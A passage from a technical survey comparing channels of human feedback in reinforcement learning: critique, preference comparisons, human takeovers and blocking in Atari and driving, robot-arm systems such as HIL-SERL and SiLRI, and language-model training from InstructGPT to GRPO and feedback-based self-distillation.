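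The people did better because they accepted many ways of winning, while the program sometimes marked good moves as wrong. This doesn't mean they would do better than a program that made no mistakes. The published margins of error are also too small, because they were calculated as if 30 training runs with the same person's labels were 30 separate observations. With the 26 people as the sample, the margin on the second board would grow from 4 points to at most about 23, which is still smaller than the people's lead of 41 points.

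However, approving of every good move isn't always the best way to teach. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students to judge an agent in a small grid with two equally good routes, one of which ran beside pits. Six said they preferred to teach the safer route, and four had no preference. With simulated teachers, a learner whose teacher approved of both routes took 177 episodes to match the best possible score. A learner whose teacher approved only of the risky route took 109, and learners whose teachers favoured the safe route were faster still. Teaching one route narrows what the learner has to explore. But in a larger grid with wide corridors and many good routes, learning was slowest when the teacher labelled only a single path.

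### What silence means

The Pac-Man volunteers left 30% of moves unlabelled on average, so Cederborg and colleagues also studied how to interpret silence. After the first round, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The volunteers then judged the same games again, mirrored so that they wouldn't recognise them.

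The labels became less useful when people believed that silence meant approval. They had less reason to press "correct", and a learner that ignores silence misses the approval they meant by it. The other instruction made little difference.

The researchers then changed how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as approval improved learning on both boards, and worked better than treating it as disapproval even for volunteers who had been told that silence meant disapproval. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people are silent when they are content, because treating silence as approval would have worked better here even if nobody had been watching. The recorded moves were better than random ones, so the learner did better when the researchers labelled every move "good" than when they labelled every move "bad".

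Luo and colleagues' takeover method, which also treats a teacher's inaction as approval, needs the same check.

### Judging actions or recommending them

Critique that labels an action "bad" doesn't tell the learner what to do instead, and this affects teachers as well as learners. In *Interaction Algorithm Effect on Human Experience with Reinforcement Learning*, Krening and Feigh (2018) had people train two agents with the same learning algorithm, one by critique and the other by action advice. Participants found action advice less frustrating and thought the agent that took it performed better and was more intelligent. One likely reason is that an agent can follow advice immediately, while critique has a visible effect only when the same situation comes up again.

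Bignold and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. People who recommended actions were more accurate than people who judged the learner's actions, gave more help per episode, and kept helping for longer. This is ambiguous as a measure of effort, because the teachers were more willing to help but also spent more time doing it.

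### Comparing pieces of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that people could train neural networks by choosing the better of two short clips. In one of their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a reward for a backflip or demonstrating one. The comparisons took less than an hour in total, or at most four seconds each on average. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that this approach takes more than 700 comparisons for a simple behaviour such as walking forward.

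*Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations in nine games. Its learner did not use the games' own scores, and in seven games it beat a learner that only copied demonstrations.

#### Groups instead of pairs

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to get more information from each answer. Their interface arranges recorded behaviours by similarity in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, watches the clips and chooses the better group, and the software turns that answer into several preferences. For example, if a group of eight beats a group of five, the software forms eight pairs so every clip appears at least once.

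Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used this group interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each, to teach the one-legged robot to move forward. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. The policies trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Groups gave the better policy in seven of the ten cases. If the two interfaces were equally good, groups would do better in seven or more cases about 17% of the time. The participants rated the group interface as more useful but harder to use, and some found it more mentally demanding.

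The 86.7% figure also overstates the gain, because preferences from the same answer are not independent. One wrong choice between groups can produce eight wrong labels. In a simulation that gave each method the same number of preferences, groups selected by the software did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups selected by a simulated user who explored the whole range of behaviours did at least as well as pairs. The advantage may therefore come mainly from letting people choose what to compare.

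#### How much the mistakes matter

The experts in this study knew to judge the clips first by movement to the right and then, in a tie, by height. They still got more than one in ten wrong. The seven participants in Ghosal and colleagues' grid world had answered comparisons almost perfectly, so judging a moving robot in a short video is evidently harder.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested error rates in this range with a scripted teacher and a simulated arm that had to press a button. A standard preference learner succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in only 2% when 15% were wrong. People's mistakes may do less harm if they fall mostly on clips of similar quality, but an error rate of 11 or 13% is not negligible.

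The remedy that Cao and colleagues propose is to start from a rough programmed reward, such as minus the distance between the robot's hand and the object, and to use preferences only to train a correction. The learned reward is then

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a),

where r₀ is the programmed part and r′ the correction. With this starting point, the arm succeeded in 99% of attempts at 10% wrong labels and 46% at 15%.

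Five volunteers then gave 400 comparisons for a window-opening task. The new method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, a widely used preference learner. The interface displayed each clip's total reward above it as a rough reference, although Cao and colleagues note that people don't judge by that total alone. A volunteer who relied on the number would have repeated the programmed reward, so the test provides little evidence of how people's own judgements differ from it.

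### Four hours of watching Atari

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) let people block a learner's bad actions, which none of the teachers above could do. It tested whether a person could keep a learner from making even one serious mistake during training. Two of the researchers watched learners play Atari games, which they slowed down to give themselves time to react, and blocked any move that would lead to a "catastrophe". The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. After four to four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the researchers' decisions took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours.

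Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. A learned blocker can fail when the learner reaches situations unlike the blocker's training examples. Mistakes in the human labels also raised the death rate in Road Runner. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting their labels in a set of 20,000 frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

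The study also compares overriding with reward. Other learners had the same human protection at the start, but afterwards received only a large penalty for each catastrophe. Their catastrophes became rare but never stopped, so the penalty was not a substitute for a permanent block. In Pong, once the learner avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalty, and with further training it gradually forgot to stay away. While still learning, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When the researchers stopped the learning and made it always take its most probable action, it attempted none.

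#### Why the labour would not scale

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the learner attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours of oversight. After 200,000 frames, the learner attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 frames. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

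A more careful learner therefore takes longer to supervise, at least if the aim is to train a replacement for the supervisor. Saunders and colleagues suggest building learners that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them. They estimate that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, a person would have to watch for at least a year to see all the ledges a learner could fall from.

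These cases were easy to oversee because the overseer could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment. In many tasks the fatal mistake comes much earlier, and the overseer would need considerable skill to spot it.

### Recordings and takeovers compared

Cai, Peng and Zhou, who also developed AIM, compared learning from recorded driving with learning from human takeovers in a driving simulator (*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, 2025). The teachers were five students with driving licences and gaming experience. Human drivers reached the destination in 95% of test drives, but a learner that copied 20,000 steps of human driving never did. A learner trained with PPL, the new method based on takeovers, reached it in 76% of drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them driven by a person.

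PPL draws the car's predicted path for the next second on the screen, so that the person can take over before anything goes wrong. But if the person takes over early, the car never reaches the dangerous positions and gets no examples of what to do there. PPL therefore assumes that the person would also prefer their action to the car's at the next four predicted positions. Applying this assumption to more positions covers more of the dangerous ones, but the same steering correction is less likely to be right in all of them.

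People drove about a seventh as many steps for PPL as for the recordings, but somebody also had to watch PPL's other 7,100 steps. PPL therefore only halved the number of steps that needed a person's attention.

Cai and colleagues ran the same tests with a trained program as the teacher. In the table, the learner asks for help in the two DAgger variants, while the teacher decides when to step in for the other takeover methods.

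| Method | Success, human teacher | Success, program | Steps driven by human | Steps driven by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 46% | 56% | 49% | 25% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 45% | 49% | 32% | 29% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 36% | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 23% | 33% | 52% | 27% |
| HACO | 11% | 36% | 63% | 26% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1% | 11% | 69% | 39% |
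| Copying recordings | 0% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Every method worked less well with human teachers than with a program acting as the teacher, even though the program was a worse driver, with a success rate of 83%. The program took over according to a fixed rule, while people vary in when they step in and how they steer. In most of the methods that let the teacher decide when to take over, people also drove for about twice the share of steps that the program did, so experiments with simulated teachers probably underestimate human effort.

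However, the methods ranked in nearly the same order with both kinds of teacher. HACO swapped places with Intervention Weighted Regression, and Expert Intervention Learning swapped with plain copying, but the gap within each pair was small with at least one of the teachers. Teegavarapu and colleagues had found that the ranking depended heavily on which simulated teacher was used. The simulated teacher here evaluated the predicted path instead of a single action, which may be closer to what people do when they see the path on their screen.

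*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) combined demonstrations with takeovers in work on simulated drones, as part of a scheme in which the person does less as the learner becomes more independent. Learning from both was faster and needed less data than conventional supervised learning.

### When a takeover expresses a taste

Drivers often take over from an assistance system that is working correctly because they want to go faster or brake later. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a system that learns from these takeovers. Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove the same 4.5-kilometre country road several times in a simulator while the system controlled the speed.

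The system uses no reward, but it has to interpret takeovers just as a reinforcement learner does. It assumes that people react late, so it applies each pedal correction starting up to three seconds before the driver pressed the pedal. It also assumes that they overreact, so it moves only halfway towards the speed they chose. If the system takes a bend at 50 km/h and the driver accelerates to 60, it will drive at about 55 on the next lap. If the driver accelerates to 60 again, it will drive at 57.5 on the lap after that.

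Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 on a five-point scale, and drivers' corrections were in effect for 23% of the driving time, down from 55%. Everyone drove with the ordinary system first, so familiarity with the road and the simulator may have contributed.

The system also learned from accidental takeovers, and the affected drivers found it irritating to undo the effects. This was partly due to the halfway rule, because after one accidental press has raised the speed from 50 to 55, braking to 50 on the next lap only lowers it to 52.5. Several drivers preferred the new speeds but were more satisfied overall with the old system, because the new one sometimes departed from the displayed speed without explanation. The display didn't show drivers that they had caused these changes themselves.

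### How far the results allow a ranking

Takeovers probably teach this kind of driving better than plain copying, since the gap between 0% and 76% is hard to explain by chance, even with only five students. Blocking clearly prevented more damage than penalties did in the Atari games, though the two overseers had chosen the catastrophes themselves and made them easy to recognise. The preference for recommending actions over judging them is based on what teachers did and felt, which is weaker evidence about what learners gain.

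To rank all four channels, an experiment would need the same people to teach the same task with each channel for the same amount of time. None of these experiments did that, and the ranking would partly depend on the task. People can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot, but few could steer the robot through one. In driving, a teacher who only compares clips afterwards cannot prevent a crash.

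## Training robots with demonstrations, takeovers and rewards

Researchers who train real robot arms rarely use just one channel. Most recent systems start from demonstrations, let an operator take over during practice, and reward the robot for finishing the task. The combination works well, but it makes it hard to measure how much each channel contributes.

### How HIL-SERL works

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described HIL-SERL, the system that most later work uses for comparison. To prepare a new task, an operator first sets up the reward by steering the arm through the task about ten times. This takes around five minutes and yields some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier learns to use camera images to distinguish the two. While the robot trains, it receives a reward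 only when the classifier judges the task complete. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

The robot then practises while the operator watches, holding a 3D mouse that can move the arm in any direction. If the robot gets stuck or seems likely to fail, the operator takes over and then hands back control. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the robot improves.

The system stores its experience in two buffers. One holds the demonstrations and the operator's actions during takeovers, while the other holds everything that happened in practice, including the takeovers. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer. If the first buffer contains 2,000 steps and the second 20,000, a step in the first is ten times as likely to be picked as a step in the second, so the robot's clumsy attempts don't outnumber the operator's examples in training.

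The learning rule is off-policy, so the robot can learn from an action no matter who chose it. Like virtual Sarsa, the rule estimates the value of the next state from what the robot's own policy would do there. The operator's actions influence the policy only through their results, because the rule does not train the robot to copy the operator.

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies for tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting shelf panels and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. All 12 succeeded in every one of 100 test trials. Eleven took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the twelfth, which used two arms to fit a timing belt, took 6 hours.

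For comparison, the HIL-SERL researchers trained imitation policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Takeovers were impractical for Jenga and pan flipping, so those imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively. The imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate, from 2% for the timing belt to 95% for clipping a cable. They took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL was faster because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more, while imitation doesn't train a robot to be faster than its teacher.

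### What the ablations separate

An ablation removes one part of a system and trains it again. On three tasks, Luo and colleagues tested enough variants to compare several combinations of channels:

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, copied | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| 200 demonstrations and reward | 48% | 0% | 100% |
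| Demonstrations and takeovers, copied | 29% | 41% | Not tested |
| Demonstrations, takeovers and reward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of reward depends on what other guidance the robot gets. When the robot had only demonstrations, adding reward raised success by 36 points on the memory card task but lowered it by 35 on the dashboard task. When it also had takeovers, adding reward raised success by 71 points on the memory card task and 59 on the dashboard task. The effect of takeovers also varied, since they were essential for the dashboard task but unnecessary for flipping.

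No variant in the table used takeovers without demonstrations, and none used policy advice. None let the operator block an action without also recording a better one, so removing takeovers removes both the protection and the examples.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the uses of a takeover. Its robot keeps a fixed policy learned from 20 demonstrations and trains a second policy that adds corrections to it. The second policy learns to copy the operator's actions and receives penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 for the three actions before a takeover, compared with a reward of 10 for success. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help, and without the copying it reached only 20%. The operator's actions mattered more here than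 the timing of the takeovers, although removing the copying also stopped the second policy from imitating the original demonstrations.

The same study also showed a weakness of the reward channel. One task was to fit a lid into a vent by inserting one edge and then the other. HIL-SERL's robot did this correctly in 84% of trials. In the rest, it pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. A reward based only on where the lid ends up would be the same for both methods.

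### Operators who are inconsistent

A robot that copies an operator performs only as well as the operator does. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that operators are consistent in some parts of a task and not in others. When operators hung a decorative knot on a hook, their movements were similar while picking up the knot but varied widely near the hook.

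Their method, SiLRI, changes how closely the robot copies the operator from state to state. It estimates the operator's average action h(s) and the spread σ(s) around it, and trains the policy π to minimise

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − h(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)).

The first term favours actions of high value, and the second penalises distance from the operator's average. At λ = 0 the robot ignores the operator, and at λ = 9 copying has nine times the weight of value. λ rises where the squared distance exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1 and falls elsewhere. The robot may therefore differ from the operator by a squared distance of 0.4 before λ rises if the spread σ(s) is 0.05, or 1.9 if it is 0.3.

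Zhao and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks. On a cabinet-opening task, SiLRI reached about 90% success after 15 minutes, about 20 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL. The robot trained with SiLRI hung a knot in all 15 test trials, compared with 8 for HG-DAgger and none for HIL-SERL. On a bin-closing task, removing the copying term delayed learning by about 13 minutes. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the robot learned quickly at first but got worse as more clumsy takeovers accumulated.

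They also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Across both operators, SiLRI's success rate stayed at about 74% late in training. HG-DAgger's averaged 63% at the end, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. One operator of each kind is too few to show how much skill matters in general, but the direction of the result agrees with the simulated RLIF experiments, in which poor teachers hurt copying most.

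#### Takeovers at the wrong moment

The timing of takeovers is inconsistent too. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robots failing, five times each, and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 33 actions in that time, so a penalty meant for the action just before a takeover can easily fall on the wrong action.

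GAINS still uses this penalty, but it estimates a range of possible results for each action instead of a single average. It discards the most optimistic estimates during training, and during practice it prefers actions whose poorer results are acceptable. Suppose that pushing a box quickly is worth 9 in six cases out of ten and −1 in the other four, when the operator steps in. Pushing it slowly is always worth 4.5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so an ordinary learner pushes quickly. Averaged over only the worst seven cases in ten, the quick push is worth about 3.3, so GAINS pushes slowly.

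In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94% success, against 50% for RLIF and 27% for HIL-SERL. In the simulated tests, a person chose when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections. For the two tasks where GAINS led most clearly, Zhang and colleagues had trained that program with GAINS itself, so the corrections may have suited their method better than its rivals. On two easier tasks, a method that partly copies the corrections did about as well as GAINS. With real robots and human corrections, GAINS took 35 to 60 minutes to pass 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug.

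### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

A successful takeover can also mislead the robot about the actions that came before it. Suppose the stairs now wreck the parcel robot, so going down them is worth 0. The robot turns left at the junction, and the operator takes over and delivers the parcel in six actions. The operator's first action is then worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90.

In principle, HIL-SERL's learning rule should still value the left turn at 0, since it uses the action the robot itself would have taken next. But the robot never took that action, so its neural network has to estimate the action's value from similar examples, and the nearest ones are the operator's. If the estimate is 5.90, the left turn is worth 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31. A beginner robot that gets through the corridor only half the time values the right turn at 3.28, so it turns left again. The proofs about virtual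 Sarsa assume that every action takes effect repeatedly, which is probably why they guarantee so little here.

Luo and colleagues had warned HIL-SERL's users against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, particularly early in training, because these inflate the value estimates and make learning unstable.

In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the error during stretches of poor behaviour before successful rescues. They compared HIL-SERL's value estimates with the discounted reward that followed. The estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11 on average. The true error is probably larger, since that reward reflects the operator's rescue.

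Their remedy, PACT, first finds the mistake. A small network learns from the demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. If its estimate falls by more than 4.5 percentage points within four steps, PACT treats that as the start of a bad stretch. It then compares the values of the robot's action and the operator's action at the moment of takeover. If the robot's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the difference from the values the robot is learning for the bad stretch. It subtracts the full difference at the end of the stretch and about 5% of it at the beginning, where the blame is less certain.

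With the same robot and 20 demonstrations per task, PACT averaged 82.5% success and HIL-SERL 58.0%. The operator controlled 32% of steps with PACT and 47% with HIL-SERL. The largest gain was on an assembly task, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. PACT's value estimates were 0.04 to 0.15 below the reward that followed, which could mean that it overcorrects. The estimates could also be right, because the robot would have received less reward without an operator to take over.

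PACT also trains the policy directly towards the operator's action at each takeover and away from the robot's own. But it doesn't correct the value estimates if the operator's action already has the higher value, even when both values are far too high. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct the values themselves as well as their order. It learns a separate set of reference values from successful human actions and uses them as a minimum for the actions a human would take. It pushes the values of up to ten robot actions before a takeover below that reference. The operator can also mark a situation as beyond recovery, and the system then assigns it the value of failing until time runs out.

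ReF-HIL also discourages actions unlike any the operator has taken, but lets the robot choose freely among similar ones. In a test with cables, the robot reached 90% success after 70 minutes, but only 45% when a penalty was added for departing from the reference action among those similar actions. Each figure comes from a single training run. Together with SiLRI's result for a fixed weight, this comparison suggests that copying the operator helps early in training but later holds back a robot that could do better than the operator.

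ReF-HIL's final policies succeeded in 92 to 100% of trials on five tasks, with 60 trials per task. Without the human-based values, success on the cable task fell from 95% to 47%. The restriction on unfamiliar actions helped less consistently, and removing it raised success on gear assembly from 95% to 100%.

### Corrections for large pretrained models

These systems train a small network for one task. A vision-language-action model is a much larger network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements for many tasks. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented Recap, a method for improving such a model with demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own experience.

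In Recap, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain in the task. An action counts as good if it leads to faster progress than expected, by a set margin. The model trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled as such, and always receives the "good" label when deployed. Physical Intelligence reported that Recap more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks. However, Recap labels every human correction as good, an assumption that SiLRI was designed to avoid.

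The company's later method, RL Token (RLT), trains a small network to adjust the actions the large model proposes, while the large model stays fixed. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an operator steps in, RLT stores the correction in place of the model's proposal. BEE stores both, so it can learn how operators change a given proposal. This also leaves a record of what the operators overruled, which an auditor would need.

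BEE applies SiLRI's idea to each direction of movement. An operator plugging in a charger might always correct the sideways position the same way but vary the height between attempts. BEE keeps the robot close to the operator's sideways corrections and gives it more freedom in height.

With equal amounts of practice data, BEE plugged in a phone charger in every test, while RLT succeeded in 58%. The large model alone had succeeded in 90%, so at this stage RLT had made it worse. RLT needed roughly three times the data to reach 97%. Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE averaged 91% success and RLT 58%, but BEE's operator still controlled 65% of the practice on aligning a cloth.

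### Reducing the operator's work

Most of these studies report only the share of steps under human control, which leaves out the time spent watching. Iavorskaia and colleagues give enough detail to compare human time roughly. They recorded 100 demonstrations in 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. The estimates below assume that 20 demonstrations took a fifth as long and that the operator watched all of the training.

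| Task | Copying 100 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations, then 10 minutes of takeovers | 20 demonstrations, then full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 30 min, 84% | 16 min, 100% | 26 min, 100% |
| Peg, hard | 30 min, 60% | 16 min, 64% | 51 min, 96% |
| Vent lid | 45 min, 80% | 19 min, 50% | 54 min, 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 60 min, 80% | 22 min, 66% | 57 min, 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 60 min, 92% | 22 min, 92% | 57 min, 100% |

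On three of the five tasks, the robot did as well or better with a session of takeovers than with the 100 demonstrations, in about half the time or less. On the vent and the two-camera cable task, the operator had to stay for most of an hour, but the robot then did better than with demonstrations alone. These results are specific to this system, which also learns from reward.

The reward takes work too. Zhao and colleagues found that a success classifier can make many mistakes in practice even if it reached 95% precision beforehand. With an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting success in each frame, a classifier would do so at least once in 63% of failed attempts lasting 100 frames. SiLRI's operators therefore also use a foot pedal to correct the reward during training.

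#### One demonstration and a set of rules

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the operator's takeovers with rules. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with a moving section of a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from that section, the system steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves the arm to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening.

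AutoSERL succeeded in 50 of 50 trials on each of six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL matched this on all six, but trained 2 minutes faster on one task, equally fast on two and 15 to 35 minutes slower on three. AutoSERL still needed a person to choose the recovery points and judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The starting positions didn't vary in these tests, which helps a system that relies on one recorded path.

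In AutoSERL's drawer-opening task, the robot's performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined if the interventions never stopped. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to reliance on the corrections.

#### A learned substitute for the operator

A fixed rule for giving help doesn't account for whether the robot still needs it. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to choose among three controllers: the robot's own policy; a correction program, which returns the arm to a recorded path; and a task-specific program, which combines ready-made movements to complete the next part of the task. The program receives a small penalty each time it uses assistance, and it periodically lets the robot work alone to test its progress. On a task that involved moving a ring, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from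 0% to 88%.

Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of the training steps and the final policies succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 54% and 84% for HIL-SERL. But the automated controllers ran 55% of the steps, so the robot needed about as much help as before. Without the task-specific program, the robot never succeeded in either of the two tasks tested. That program now contained much of the operator's knowledge of the task, and the 0.77% doesn't include the work of preparing it. A person also had to remain available to stop unsafe movements.

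AutoSERL averaged a 74% success rate in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In one attempt, the gripper closed without grasping the ring, and AutoSERL still guided the empty arm along the recorded path. Its rules use the arm's position but don't check whether the gripper is holding anything.

### Why the scores for HIL-SERL differ so much

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial in its original tests and almost never in some later ones. Each row below gives the range across tasks.

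| Study | Tasks | HIL-SERL | The study's new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | 12 | 100% | Same |
| Liu and colleagues (AutoSERL) | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Lin and colleagues (UniIntervene++) | 5 | 75–90% | 85–97% |
| Liu and colleagues (PACT) | 5 | 10–85% | 63–95% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues (Res-HIL) | 5 | 0–100% | 88–100% |
| Zhao and colleagues (SiLRI) | 4 | 0–93% | 67–100% |
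| Luo and colleagues (ReF-HIL) | 5 | 0–17% | 92–100% |

The reruns differ in their tasks and in how much space the robot has to explore. SiLRI let objects move by up to 30 cm in each direction and didn't restrict rotation, and it puts the range in earlier studies at less than 10 cm. Of the reruns, HIL-SERL did best in AutoSERL's, which had fixed starting positions and tight limits on movement. Training time also matters. Res-HIL allowed at most 45 minutes, less than any task took in the original study, but PACT gave HIL-SERL more than two hours on an assembly task and it still reached only 10%. Every rerun was also done by a team with a competing method, which presumably knew better how to tune its own system.

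The SiLRI and ReF-HIL papers both tested HIL-SERL and SiLRI on pushing a T-shaped block. HIL-SERL scored 27% in the SiLRI paper and 17% in the ReF-HIL paper, while SiLRI scored 67% and 55%. These results are fairly close, so a single faulty installation is unlikely to explain HIL-SERL's low scores.

The reruns also change the comparison between copying and reward. HG-DAgger, which learns only by copying, lost to HIL-SERL in all the original comparisons. In the reruns, it beat HIL-SERL on all five ReF-HIL tasks, by 87% to 17% on the T-shaped block, and beat or equalled it on the four SiLRI tasks. Copying produces a usable policy within minutes. Learning from reward is slower because it depends on successes, which are rare in a large workspace, but it can eventually produce a faster and more reliable policy. For a team with an hour of robot time and a large workspace, SiLRI's approach of copying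 closely at first and relaxing later is a better choice than either method alone.

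## Training language models with examples, ratings and written feedback

Companies that train language models usually start with copying and move on to reward, as the robotics teams do. In a language model, the state is the conversation so far, including the part of the answer the model has already written. An action is the next token, a word or part of a word, so a 500-token answer takes 500 steps. The policy gives every possible token a probability.

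An answer written for the model to copy is a demonstration, and training on such answers is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers usually use ratings and rankings of the model's own answers to train a reward model. A written comment on an answer is policy advice, because it describes a better answer without specifying which words to change. Overrides matter mainly for agents, which run commands and edit files, when a person must approve a command before it runs.

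### InstructGPT and what has changed since

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), established the order of training stages that many later systems followed. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors to teach it to follow instructions.

First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to copy them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, the model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and PPO, a policy-gradient method, made answers with high predicted reward more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from moving far from the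 policy it had learned by copying.

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the second stage produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These carried less information than the same number of separate judgements would have. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together during training.

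The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If each independently picked the better answer with the same probability, that probability would be about 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The guidance was good enough that contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

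Programs and models now do much of the contractors' work. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models also write many of the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its model Claude on generated documents about its constitution (a text on how Claude should behave), on examples of good answers to difficult questions, and on varied reinforcement-learning tasks. Claude drafts and revises many of the examples, so a sentence in the constitution, including a mistaken one, can influence thousands of them.

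### One score for a whole answer

A written example gives the model a target for every token, while a check of the final result gives it a single number. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, gets more information from that number by comparing several answers to the same question. In the simplest form of GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0, each token in the correct answers gets +0.75 and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.25, so a sound opening line in a wrong answer gets the same −0.25 as the line with the mistake.

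If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail eight times in a row about 92% of the time. One correct example would be valuable here, as demonstrations were for the robot arms that never succeeded with reward alone.

### Turning written feedback into a training target

A model can often correct its answer after reading what was wrong with it. Two methods from 2026 use this to turn written feedback into a target for each token, even when nobody has written out a solution.

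In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the second one when it sees only the question, so that it improves even without a critique.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that uses feedback without needing a second answer from the model. SDPO shows the model the feedback and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its first answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With the feedback in view, "+ 1" becomes less likely, while most of the answer remains about as likely as before.

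The advantage of a token is

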